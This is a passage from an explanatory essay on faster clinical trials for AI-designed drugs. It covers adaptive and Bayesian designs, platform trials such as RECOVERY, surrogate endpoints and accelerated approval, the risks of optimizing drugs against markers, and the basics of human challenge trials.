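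A trial can also start with several doses and drop the weaker ones. This can merge phases 2 and 3 and remove the gap between them. But the dose that looks best probably does so partly by chance. If three doses work equally well, the estimated effect of the best-looking one will on average be too high by about 0.85 standard errors. If investigators count the early patients in the final analysis, they have to correct for this selection. The same caution applies to rentosertib, whose gain in lung capacity came from the best of three dosing schedules.

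Enrichment means limiting later recruitment to patients who seem likely to respond, such as those whose tumours carry a certain mutation. If a drug works in only 40% of patients, the average effect in a trial that enrols everyone is only 40% as large as in a trial of responders alone, and the trial needs about six times as many people. As with endpoints, researchers must name the marker in the plan in advance, so that nobody can pick one that fits the results by chance. They must also divide the 5% error rate between the whole group and the subgroup. An enriched trial provides little evidence about the patients it stopped enrolling.

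### Shifting patients to the better arm

In response-adaptive assignment, a new patient's chance of receiving each treatment depends on the results so far. If a treatment seems to be working, more of the later patients get it. The method appeals to patients, and in a trial with many arms it can identify the best one sooner.

In a two-arm trial, assigning more patients to the treatment that is doing better often weakens the comparison. A trial that assigns 80% of its patients to the drug needs about 56% more people than one that divides them equally, because the control arm is so small. In an extreme case, reported from Michigan in 1985, eleven newborns with failing lungs were treated with a heart–lung machine and survived, while the one baby assigned to ordinary treatment died. Many doctors found one control patient unconvincing. A British trial later divided 185 babies about equally, and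 30 of 93 died with the machine compared with 54 of 92 without it.

Response-adaptive assignment can also make an ineffective drug look effective. For example, a trial might test a useless drug while improvements in hospital care lower the disease's death rate from 30% to 20%. The first 1,000 patients, enrolled before care improves, are split equally. By chance, the drug group does better early on, so the trial assigns the drug to 80% of the next 1,000 patients, who enroll after care improves. In the combined results, 23.8% of the drug arm and 27.1% of the control arm have died, because a larger share of the drug arm received the better care. Comparing patients only with others who enrolled in the same period removes this bias.

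### Bayesian designs and borrowed data

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is what investigators believed about the drug's effect before the trial, and updates it with the trial's results. The analysis gives a probability, such as a 98% chance that the drug works. In the other analyses described so far, earlier evidence affects how people interpret a result but does not enter the calculation.

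The FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods on January 9, 2026 (Eglovitch, *FDA issues guidance on use of Bayesian methods to support drug development* (2026)). These methods have had a limited role in pivotal drug trials, according to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Under the draft, a company may use them for its main analysis if it justifies any earlier data it includes and shows that those data won't bias the result. It must also set the prior and the standard for success in advance and simulate how the design performs (Healthcare Economist, *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026)). The FDA expects the most benefit in rare and childhood diseases, where patients are scarce.

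An example shows what such a company gains and risks by borrowing data from an adult trial. Suppose a small trial in children finds an improvement of 4 points with a standard error of 2.5. On its own, this result gives about a 95% probability that the drug works, below the required 97.5%. A trial in adults found an improvement of 5 points with the same standard error. If statisticians give the adult data half weight, the probability rises to 98%, enough for the drug to pass.

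But if the drug does nothing in children, this design has about an 8% chance of passing it, compared with 2.5% without borrowing. If the adult data are given full weight, the chance is 22%. Regulators may reasonably accept the higher risk for a deadly childhood disease if the adult and childhood forms are similar. A prior based on an AI system's prediction would be harder to justify because, unlike the adult data, it would come from the drug's designer.

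Repeated looks at trial data need no correction if the prior accurately describes the drugs entering trials. Some Bayesian statisticians argue against correcting on the grounds that the probability means the same thing whenever one calculates it, but regulators can't count on an accurate prior, particularly for candidates from a new AI system. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* simulated useless treatments and found that stopping the trial once the probability of benefit was high enough produced false positives well above 5% of the time. Conventional stopping boundaries kept the false positive rate at the intended level.

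### The international guideline

Adaptive trials often run in several countries, so companies want regulators to agree on the rules. On June 25, 2025, ICH, the council that sets common technical standards, endorsed a draft guideline called E20. Pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* says the draft covers false-positive control, accurate estimates of the effect and protection of the trial's integrity. The EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* says companies must specify possible changes before the trial starts.

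E20 was still a draft in September 2026, when statisticians discussed it at a workshop (American Statistical Association's *Navigating ICH E20* (2026)). ICH met again in November, but GMP Publishing names only one guideline from that meeting, on how long drugs keep. Until ICH finishes E20, regional rules such as the FDA's 2019 guidance still apply (On Biostatistics (2025)). RAPS reports that industry groups broadly support the draft, but that some told ICH many of its requirements apply equally to ordinary trials. This objection is reasonable, since dropouts and badly chosen endpoints can ruin any trial, adaptive or not.

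### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, the best-known platform trial, tested COVID-19 treatments in British hospitals and was led by Martin Landray and Peter Horby of Oxford University. The investigators enrolled their first patient on March 19, 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. On June 16, 98 days after the draft, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

RECOVERY was fast mainly because it was simple. Nearly any hospital patient with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 could join, unless a doctor thought a treatment would be too risky for them. Staff at 176 National Health Service organizations obtained consent and entered a few details online, and a computer assigned the treatment. The main endpoint was death within 28 days, which needed no extra scans or visits. By June 8, the trial had randomized 11,303 people, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in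 COVID-19*.

An independent committee reviewed the interim results, and investigators added or removed treatments as evidence arrived. The table shows six of the comparisons, with the treated group first. In the early comparisons, the usual-care arm was about twice as large as the treated group because several drugs shared it.

| Treatment | Patients | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 / 4,321 | 22.9% / 25.7% |
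| Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug | 1,561 / 3,155 | 27.0% / 25.0% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV treatment | 1,616 / 3,424 | 23% / 22% |
| Azithromycin, an antibiotic | 2,582 / 5,181 | 22% / 22% |
| Plasma from recovered patients | 5,795 / 5,763 | 24% / 24% |
| Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug | 2,022 / 2,094 | 31% / 35% |

Doctors had been giving the four useless treatments to large numbers of patients. Dexamethasone, by contrast, unexpectedly worked. *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19* recounts that early US guidance had advised against steroids because of experience with related viruses.

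The benefit of dexamethasone depended on how ill patients were. Among those on ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among those who needed no extra oxygen, the figures were 17.8% and 14.0% (*Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*). The second difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat mild cases. A smaller trial could not have reliably detected that the drug's effect differed between these groups.

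Small trials had trouble detecting any effect on deaths. CoDEX, a Brazilian trial, enrolled 299 patients with severe lung failure. Those on dexamethasone spent 6.6 days alive and off a ventilator, compared with 4.0 for the others, but the difference in deaths was not significant (*Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19*). Even if the drug reduced deaths as much as it did among ventilated patients in RECOVERY, a trial of that size had only about 60% power to detect the reduction.

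*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* notes that RECOVERY had no placebo, so patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. That could have affected other care, but it could hardly have affected the count of deaths. Conditions were also unusually favourable for a trial, because about a quarter of patients died within a month and one national health service treated nearly all the patients. An AI-designed drug would also need safety tests before such a trial, whereas doctors had already used dexamethasone for decades.

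### I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP

RECOVERY kept fixed odds of assignment for each comparison. I-SPY 2, an American platform that has tested breast cancer drugs since 2010, changes the odds as data arrive. It classifies tumours by their biology and gives new patients a better chance of receiving drugs that seem to work in their type. A drug "graduates" when a Bayesian model estimates at least an 85% chance that it would succeed in a 300-patient phase 3 trial. The endpoint is whether any invasive cancer remains at surgery, so results come within months.

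One of I-SPY 2's early graduates was a combination of veliparib and carboplatin for triple-negative breast cancer, a hard-to-treat type. The model estimated that the combination eliminated the cancer in 51% of patients, compared with 26% on standard treatment. A phase 3 trial of 634 patients then separated the effects of the two drugs. Chemotherapy with carboplatin eliminated the cancer in 58% of patients, compared with 53% when veliparib was added. I-SPY 2 had found a combination that worked, but veliparib contributed nothing. The platform is therefore good for choosing drugs to test further, but its results don't replace a pivotal trial.

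REMAP-CAP began in 2016 as a trial of pneumonia treatments in intensive care and added COVID-19 patients in 2020. It can randomize the same patient separately for several kinds of treatment, such as an antibiotic and a steroid, so each patient helps answer more than one question. As results come in, it assigns more patients to the treatments that are doing better, and it stops a comparison when the probability of benefit passes a set level. Before RECOVERY had its own result on tocilizumab, REMAP-CAP reported that the drug reduced hospital deaths from 36% to 28%.

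### Overestimated effects and changing controls

RECOVERY's estimate for tocilizumab was half as large, a reduction of 4 percentage points instead of 8. Its patients were generally less severely ill, which may explain some of the gap. Early stopping could also explain some of it, because trials are more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the effect. In the example of a drug that cuts deaths by 3 points, an O'Brien–Fleming trial can stop at the second look only if the observed difference is about 4.7 points or more, so every trial that stops there overstates the benefit by at least half. The drug does work, but doctors would overestimate its benefit when weighing it against side effects or another drug. Stopping early also makes harms harder to detect, because fewer patients have been studied.

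Another weakness of a long-running platform is that its control arm may include people who enrolled before a new drug joined, and they differ from the treated patients in much the same way as historical controls do. For example, British doctors began giving dexamethasone as usual care after June 2020, so patients in an earlier control arm had worse odds of survival than those who joined later. Comparing tocilizumab patients with the earlier group would have credited tocilizumab with dexamethasone's benefit.

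The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a revised draft on platform and similar trials, recommends comparing each drug only with controls who could have received it and enrolled during the same period. It allows exceptions in rare cases, such as a disease with very few patients, if the company agrees on the method with the agency before the trial starts. This is a sensible default, since a platform trial needs many fewer patients than separate trials even without the controls who enrolled earlier.

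### Slow diseases

Interim analyses keep few patients from enrolling when outcomes take a long time to appear. If the 320 or so patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial join at a steady rate over 26 months, half of the one-year results will be available after 25 months, when about 308 patients have enrolled. Stopping then could bring the answer forward by about a year, but it would keep only about 12 patients from enrolling. For a disease with a five-year outcome, recruitment would usually end before the first useful interim analysis.

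Statisticians also have to decide how to handle patients whose results are still pending when a trial stops. *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* found that three designs for such trials performed almost identically when used with O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds. Better statistics therefore can't recover much of the time lost waiting for results. Using an earlier marker of the outcome could, but the trial's reliability would then depend on how well the marker predicts the outcome.

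### Ten drugs and one control arm

If AI produces many candidates for the same disease, testing each in a separate trial wastes patients on repeated control arms. Ten ordinary trials with n patients per arm need 20n people, half of them controls. A platform that tests all ten at once can use one control arm instead. The FDA's draft shows that for k drugs, power is greatest when the control arm is √k times as large as each drug arm. With the power of separate trials, the total is then:

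Total patients = n × (1 + √k)² / 2

For ten drugs, this comes to about 8.7n, a saving of 57%. The next table applies the formula to drugs that cut deaths from 10% to 7%, where n is about 1,800.

| Drugs tested | Patients in separate trials | Patients with a shared control arm | Chance of being a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,200 | 5,200 | 41% |
| 5 | 18,000 | 9,400 | 31% |
| 10 | 36,000 | 15,600 | 24% |

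These figures assume that all the drugs enter together. If they arrive at different times, they share fewer controls and the saving shrinks. Each of the ten drugs would also have about 1,200 patients instead of 1,800, which makes rare side effects harder to find. And if the control arm did badly by chance, all ten drugs would look better than they are. Blinding is awkward when some drugs are pills and others are infusions, because patients may need a dummy version of each.

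Some of the patients saved by a shared platform could be used to get stronger evidence. A platform with about 30,000 patients in total could hold each of ten drugs to the false-positive rate of two trials, and it would still need fewer patients than ten ordinary trials, which would take 36,000. The stricter standard would help if many of the AI-designed candidates were weak.

A standing platform also saves administrative time, because its hospitals have already signed contracts and trained staff, and the operator can add a drug by amending the existing protocol. The FDA wants to see the amendment at least 30 days before the change. The operator can be independent of the companies whose drugs it tests, so that a drug's designer doesn't control the random assignment or the analysis.

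Companies may still prefer their own trials, where they control the timing and don't risk an unflattering comparison with a rival's drug. Platform trials are also harder for hospitals to run. A group representing trial sites questioned whether the FDA's recommendations were practical for sites, according to RAPS's *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA’s revised master protocols guidance*. The FDA also expects drugs to have been tested in humans before they enter a platform trial meant to support approval, so phase 1 could become the next bottleneck.

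With hundreds of candidates and room for ten, someone would have to choose which drugs enter the trial, and AI forecasts could help. A wrong forecast might delay a good drug, but it could not make a useless one pass, because every drug admitted would still be tested in the randomized comparison.

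## Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Even with an adaptive design, researchers who count fractures, heart attacks or deaths must wait for them to happen. They can get results earlier by measuring a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as tumour size or a blood value that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. An osteoporosis drug, for example, raises bone density within months, while a difference in fractures emerges over several years.

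A marker can also make a trial smaller. Researchers can measure bone density in every patient, whereas most patients in a fracture trial never break a bone and so add little information. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates in *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* that a trial based on bone density needs 500 to 1,000 patients and costs less than $100 million, a fraction of the size and cost of a fracture trial.

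### What makes a marker valid

Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce many extra beats die more often than other survivors. The extra beats might cause the deaths, or a badly scarred heart might cause both. In the second case, a drug that stops the beats but leaves the scar would save nobody. The correlation among patients would be the same either way, so it can't show which explanation is right. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) emphasizes that a valid marker has to predict how the outcome changes when doctors treat the patient.

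The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition in 1989. Under it, a test of whether a treatment affects the marker must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome (*Informed decision‐making* gives the derivation). Statisticians usually check four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the marker.
3. The marker predicts the outcome.
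4. Among patients with the same marker value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition, which is the strictest, is that P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker). For example, two women with the same bone density should have the same risk of fracture, even if one of them reached that density by taking a drug.

Prentice's conditions are hard to verify in a single trial. The fourth requires evidence that a difference is absent, but a small trial may miss a real one, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes. Comparing patients with equal marker values also loses the benefit of random assignment. If a treated woman and an untreated one end the trial with the same bone density, the treated one probably started with weaker bones. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints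 in drug development process* warns that ignoring factors that affect both the marker and the outcome can lead to the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a marker associated with better health but harms patients.

Researchers now usually test a surrogate marker by pooling many randomized trials. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the drug's effect on the marker along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the marker effects explain, and researchers often call a value above 0.65 strong. Because each trial assigns patients to groups at random, a condition that affects both the marker and the outcome, such as a scarred heart, can't systematically bias the comparison within a trial.

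The points come from existing drugs, so an AI-designed drug that works in a new way may fall far from the line.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the marker

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts their reasoning that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The drugs did suppress the beats. The FDA had approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a dangerous rhythm disorder.

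The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Investigators first gave each patient a drug, and only patients whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main comparison, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate endpoint. They then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to continue on encainide or flecainide or to take a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial in 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months.

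| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. A continuation of the trial tested a third drug, moricizine, and also stopped early because more patients died on it (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*). These drugs probably caused deaths by slowing the heart's electrical signals. In scarred tissue, a slow signal can circle back and set off the fatal rhythm that doctors were trying to prevent.

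There had been an earlier warning in a British trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. Nine of the 48 treated patients died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Severe rhythm disturbances were rarer among the treated patients who remained in the study, and the researchers concluded that the drug was effective against these disturbances (*Outcome based subgroup analysis*). They attributed the deaths to chance. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the results, from 1980, appeared only in 1993.

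CAST showed that flecainide can be harmful, but doctors still prescribe it for rhythm problems in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to too many kinds of heart disease, since CAST's patients had damaged hearts and few had undergone procedures to reopen blocked arteries. Relying on a marker can therefore mislead doctors treating one group of patients but do no harm in another.

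### HIV and leukaemia

Early trials of HIV treatment relied on the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, as a marker. In the European Concorde trial, which enrolled 1,749 people without symptoms, those who started the drug zidovudine at once had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but they did not live longer. After three years, 92% of those who started at once were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited.

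The amount of virus in the blood, or viral load, proved more reliable. In a US trial of 1,156 patients, adding a third drug, indinavir, to two others reduced viral load much further, and the share of patients who developed AIDS or died fell from 11% to 6%. Other trials of drug combinations showed the same pattern, and the FDA came to accept viral load as evidence for full approval.

Imatinib, the leukaemia drug that Prasad and Makary used as their example, also had a good marker. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces and create a faulty gene, whose protein makes blood cells multiply. Imatinib blocks that protein. It improved blood counts and reduced the share of cells with the abnormal chromosome, and the FDA approved it less than three months after receiving the application. In a later randomized trial of 1,106 patients, an estimated 76% of those on imatinib had no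 detectable abnormal cells after 18 months, compared with 15% on the older treatment. About 83% of the imatinib group were alive after ten years.

Viral load and counts of abnormal cells measure the cause of the disease, while extra heartbeats were probably only one consequence of a scar. The effects on viral load and abnormal cells were also very large, so an unnoticed harm was less likely to cancel the benefit.

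### How accelerated approval works

The FDA grants ordinary approval based on a few validated surrogates, such as LDL cholesterol for heart disease. In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, it created accelerated approval, which allows less certain surrogates or intermediate endpoints but requires a later trial to confirm the benefit.

The company must first show that its drug treats a serious condition and offers an advantage over existing treatments. It then runs a trial that measures the marker, and the FDA judges whether the effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. If the agency approves the drug, doctors can prescribe it while the company runs a confirmatory trial. A good result leads to full approval. If the trial fails or the company never completes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval, though it doesn't have to.

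For years, confirmatory trials were the weak point of accelerated approval. Companies that had not started one before approval took a median of 18.5 months to begin, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026). Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, few want to risk being assigned to a control arm. In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of 104 unfinished confirmatory trials had passed their original deadline.

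In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a company have the confirmatory trial under way before approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), still a draft, explains when a trial counts as under way. Kaltenboeck and colleagues list three conditions: a realistic completion date, evidence of progress towards it, and patients already enrolling.

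The faster withdrawal procedure has been used in one contested case, that of the blood cancer drug Pepaxto. Its confirmatory trial had found more deaths among patients taking it than among those taking the comparison drug, and it was withdrawn seven months after the FDA proposed doing so. Under the older procedure, Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for 30 months after the FDA first proposed to withdraw it, because its maker appealed.

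### How many approvals hold up

Counts of accelerated approvals differ because some analysts include vaccines and gene therapies and others don't. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum, 2026) gives the most recent count. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* gives a broader one, and *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers only cancer drugs. All three count each use of a drug separately.

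| Source | Approvals | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnebaum, 1992 to December 2025 | 291 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Friends of Cancer Research, 1992 to December 2024 | 344 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022, as of August 2024 | 167 | 61% | 19% | 20% |

Of the cancer approvals that had reached an outcome, 23% had been withdrawn. Ronnebaum found published reasons for 37 withdrawals. In 54% of these, the confirmatory trial had not shown a benefit, and in 27% nobody had carried out the trial.

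Accelerated approvals now seem to reach an outcome sooner. For cancer drugs, the average time to full approval fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. Part of the apparent improvement arises because the averages omit the slowest recent cases, which are still unresolved. Most of the 2014–2024 period also came before the new law.

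A cancer drug can receive full approval without evidence that patients live longer or feel better. Mauro (2024) reports a study of 46 cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, but only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. At least nine conversions relied on weaker evidence, usually a delay in tumour growth. Some of those nine drugs may still extend life, but trials can miss the difference because control patients often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows.

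The confirmatory trials that FDA requires sometimes use a surrogate endpoint too. FDA approved Ojemda, a drug for childhood brain tumours, in April 2024, and the drug is on the agency's *Ongoing* list of unconfirmed cancer approvals. Its confirmatory trial is due in April 2032, and the primary endpoint is whether tumours shrink.

Accelerated approval at least requires another trial to confirm the drug's benefit, while regular approval carries no general duty to do so, even when it is based on a surrogate endpoint. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates.

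### Aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen stopped its two pivotal trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. When the remaining data arrived, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed decline by 22%, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other found no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

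In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite its advisory committee's objections, reasoning that clearing amyloid from the brain was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Three committee members resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the US health programme for older people, restricted coverage.

The critics had a strong argument. A surrogate is useful when the real outcome isn't known yet, but these trials had measured the patients' decline directly. The antibody had cleared amyloid in both trials, and only one showed a benefit. The FDA was using amyloid to settle whether the drug slowed decline, a question on which it had better, though conflicting, evidence.

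Later results partly supported the marker. Lecanemab (Leqembi), another antibody that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial of 1,795 people, a difference of 0.45 points on the same scale. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023, six months after its accelerated approval. Clearing amyloid therefore probably helps a little, but this doesn't show that aducanumab helps. The two drugs differ in dose and in how they bind amyloid, and about 35% of patients on high-dose aducanumab had brain swelling visible on scans. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024, citing other priorities, and ended the confirmatory trial that could have shown whether it works.

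Even a sensible marker can't justify approval if the drug barely changes it. Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which boys lack a muscle protein called dystrophin. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that FDA staff thought restoring 10% of the normal level might help, but the agency approved the drug in 2016 based on levels below 1%. Ten years later, the company still has not confirmed a benefit.

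### Twelve years to qualify bone density

Drug companies usually negotiate with the FDA over a marker for one drug at a time. Since 2016, researchers have also been able to ask the agency to "qualify" a marker, after which any company can use it for the stated purpose. Bone density is the only surrogate endpoint to have completed this process.

Bone density should have been an easy surrogate endpoint to validate, because doctors had measured it routinely since the 1980s and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it alongside fractures. In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE, which eventually pooled records from more than 150,000 patients in about 50 randomized trials. For both spine fractures and fractures of other bones, at least one measure of density reached an R² above 0.65.

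Getting the data took until 2018, because companies had merged, sold drugs to one another and imposed different legal conditions. The researchers did this alongside their university jobs, with about $2 million over the whole period. The FDA review then took another seven years. IFP says funding was low because every company benefits from a qualified marker, whoever paid for the work.

On December 19, 2025, the FDA qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint for phase 3 trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The qualification does not cover men, and the 24-month measurement rules out the trials of under 18 months that IFP had hoped for.

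Teslo suggests that AI could help find new markers and analyse data from many trials. AI would have saved SABRE little time, because the analysis was not the slow part. For a new marker, researchers would also have to wait for trials that measure both the marker and the outcome.

Smaller trials can also miss serious harms. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib reduced fractures in a trial of about 16,000 women, but 2.3% of the women on the drug had a stroke, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo, and Merck stopped developing it. In a bone-density trial with 500 women per arm, the same rates would produce about 12 strokes on the drug and nine on placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A two-year trial would record even fewer strokes.

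### When the marker becomes the target

Goodhart's law is that a measure used as a target becomes a worse measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about governments that tried to control the economy through money supply statistics. Something similar can happen when a drug designer searches for molecules that improve a marker.

Suppose the marker and the true benefit each follow a bell curve across possible drugs, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. The best of 1,000 candidates by the marker will score about 3.2 on average, so its expected benefit is 0.5 × 3.2, or 1.6. That is half what the marker suggests, but still much better than a random choice, and the chance that the drug is worse than average is only about 3%. Under these assumptions, searching more candidates always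 raises the expected benefit of the one chosen.

The search can do harm only if some candidates improve the marker without improving the outcome, or while making it worse. In a 1990 trial of 202 women, for example, fluoride raised the density of the spine by 35% but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures. The women on fluoride had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, compared with 24 on placebo. Fluoride had changed the chemistry of the bone mineral, making it denser and more brittle.

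To see how such shortcuts affect a search, suppose one candidate in 1,000 scores 6 on the marker but has a benefit of −2. The other 999 follow the original pattern.

| Candidates searched | Expected benefit without shortcuts | Chance of picking a harmful shortcut | Expected benefit with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | More than 99.9% | −2.0 |

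A modest search improves the result, but a large one almost guarantees choosing a harmful drug. Ordinary validation would give little warning, because the shortcuts only lower the correlation across all candidates from 0.50 to 0.48. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how common such shortcuts are for real markers. If only one candidate in a million had one, a search of 1,000 would be quite safe.

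A strong optimizer is more likely to find drugs that improve a marker without treating the disease, because it examines more candidates and keeps the ones with the most extreme scores. It may also explore kinds of chemistry that were absent from the trials used to validate the marker. Moving a marker is often easier than curing a disease, so drugs that only move the marker may outnumber cures among the top candidates. This can happen without any intent to deceive, which is a separate problem.

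AI drug design does not yet put this much pressure on clinical markers. Companies take only a few candidates into human trials, and nobody can test 10,000 molecules for their effect on patients' bone density. Today's systems mostly optimize laboratory properties, such as how tightly a molecule binds its target. The danger would grow if developers trained models to predict markers in patients and then searched millions of molecules for those with the best predicted results.

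### Can better markers prevent this?

One remedy is to use several markers. If four markers each have a correlation of 0.5 with benefit and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about 0.76. The best of 1,000 candidates would then have an expected benefit of about 2.5 instead of 1.6. A drug that improves markers without helping patients would also have to improve the average of all four. But markers often share errors. Bone scans of the hip and the spine would both have been misleading about fluoride, whereas a test of how much force a bone withstands would not.

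The Pfizer heart drug torcetrapib shows why it helps to add markers of harm, not just more markers of benefit. In a trial of 15,067 patients, it raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by 25%, but 93 patients died on the drug and 59 on placebo. Both cholesterol changes wrongly suggested that the drug would help patients, while a rise in blood pressure of about 5 mmHg was a warning of harm.

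Another approach is to choose markers that lie on the causal path to the disease, as viral load does. This avoids the error behind CAST, where a scar may have caused both the marker and the deaths. But a drug that lowers viral load may still cause harm in another way, such as by damaging the liver. Researchers can also be wrong about the causal path, as they were with pelacarsen, which lowered lipoprotein(a) without protecting the heart.

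Regulators could also judge a drug by endpoints withheld from its designer. For instance, the designer might optimize bone density while an independent laboratory tested bone strength in animals. IFP notes that before human trials, companies must now show in animals that density and strength go together, and that fluoride would fail this requirement. A withheld test loses its value if the designer can keep submitting candidates. If 40 useless candidates each have a 2.5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and a designer that learns which ones passed can start to optimize for the test. Regulators would have to limit the number of attempts or change the test. They also couldn't keep the main endpoint of a pivotal trial secret, because the company has to plan the trial around it.

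Outcomes that patients care about, such as fractures, are the hardest to exploit, because a drug that prevents fractures has achieved what the surrogate marker was supposed to predict. The drug could still cause other harm, as odanacatib did with strokes, so the trial also has to record deaths and serious illness. For an AI-designed drug that works in a new way, a regulator could grant early access based on a surrogate, but only after the company has finished enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial. Patients with a serious disease would get the drug years sooner, and its approval would last only if that trial showed a benefit.

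## Human challenge trials

Infectious disease researchers can make the outcome itself happen sooner instead of relying on a surrogate endpoint. In a human challenge trial, they give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo, deliberately expose them to the microbe and count how many become infected or ill. These trials enrol 55 volunteers on average, compared with 1,262 for all treatment trials on the US registry, according to *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

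### How researchers run one

Researchers first choose a strain of the microbe that resembles those in circulation and that doctors can treat. They prepare it to pharmaceutical standards, and the FDA regulates it as an experimental drug (Adams-Phipps, Toomey and colleagues, *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety*, 2022). Some microbes are hard to prepare, such as the hepatitis C virus, which barely grows in the laboratory. *Challenge Inoculum for Hepatitis C Virus Controlled Human Infection Model*, by Liang, Law and colleagues, therefore recommends taking the virus from infected people and testing it in volunteers step by step.

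Researchers next look for volunteers who are unlikely to become seriously ill. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a British COVID-19 study in which doctors checked volunteers' blood, lungs and hearts and accepted only adults aged 18 to 30. Some trials of gut infections turn away people who handle food for a living, in case they spread the microbe. Researchers may also test whether volunteers understand the risks.

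Researchers then give the microbe to a small group of unvaccinated volunteers to find the right dose. If the dose is too low, too few people become infected for the trial to show whether a vaccine works. If it is too high, it may make volunteers dangerously ill or overwhelm a vaccine that would protect them in ordinary life.

In the vaccine trial that follows, researchers randomly assign new volunteers to vaccine or placebo, wait for an immune response and expose both groups to the pathogen, for example with a drink or drops in the nose. If the infection can spread, volunteers stay in isolation. In the British study they stayed for at least 17 days, had their virus levels measured twice a day and went home only after their swabs were clear on two consecutive days. Staff give rescue treatment when a volunteer reaches a set level of illness or after a fixed time, and follow-up may last a year.

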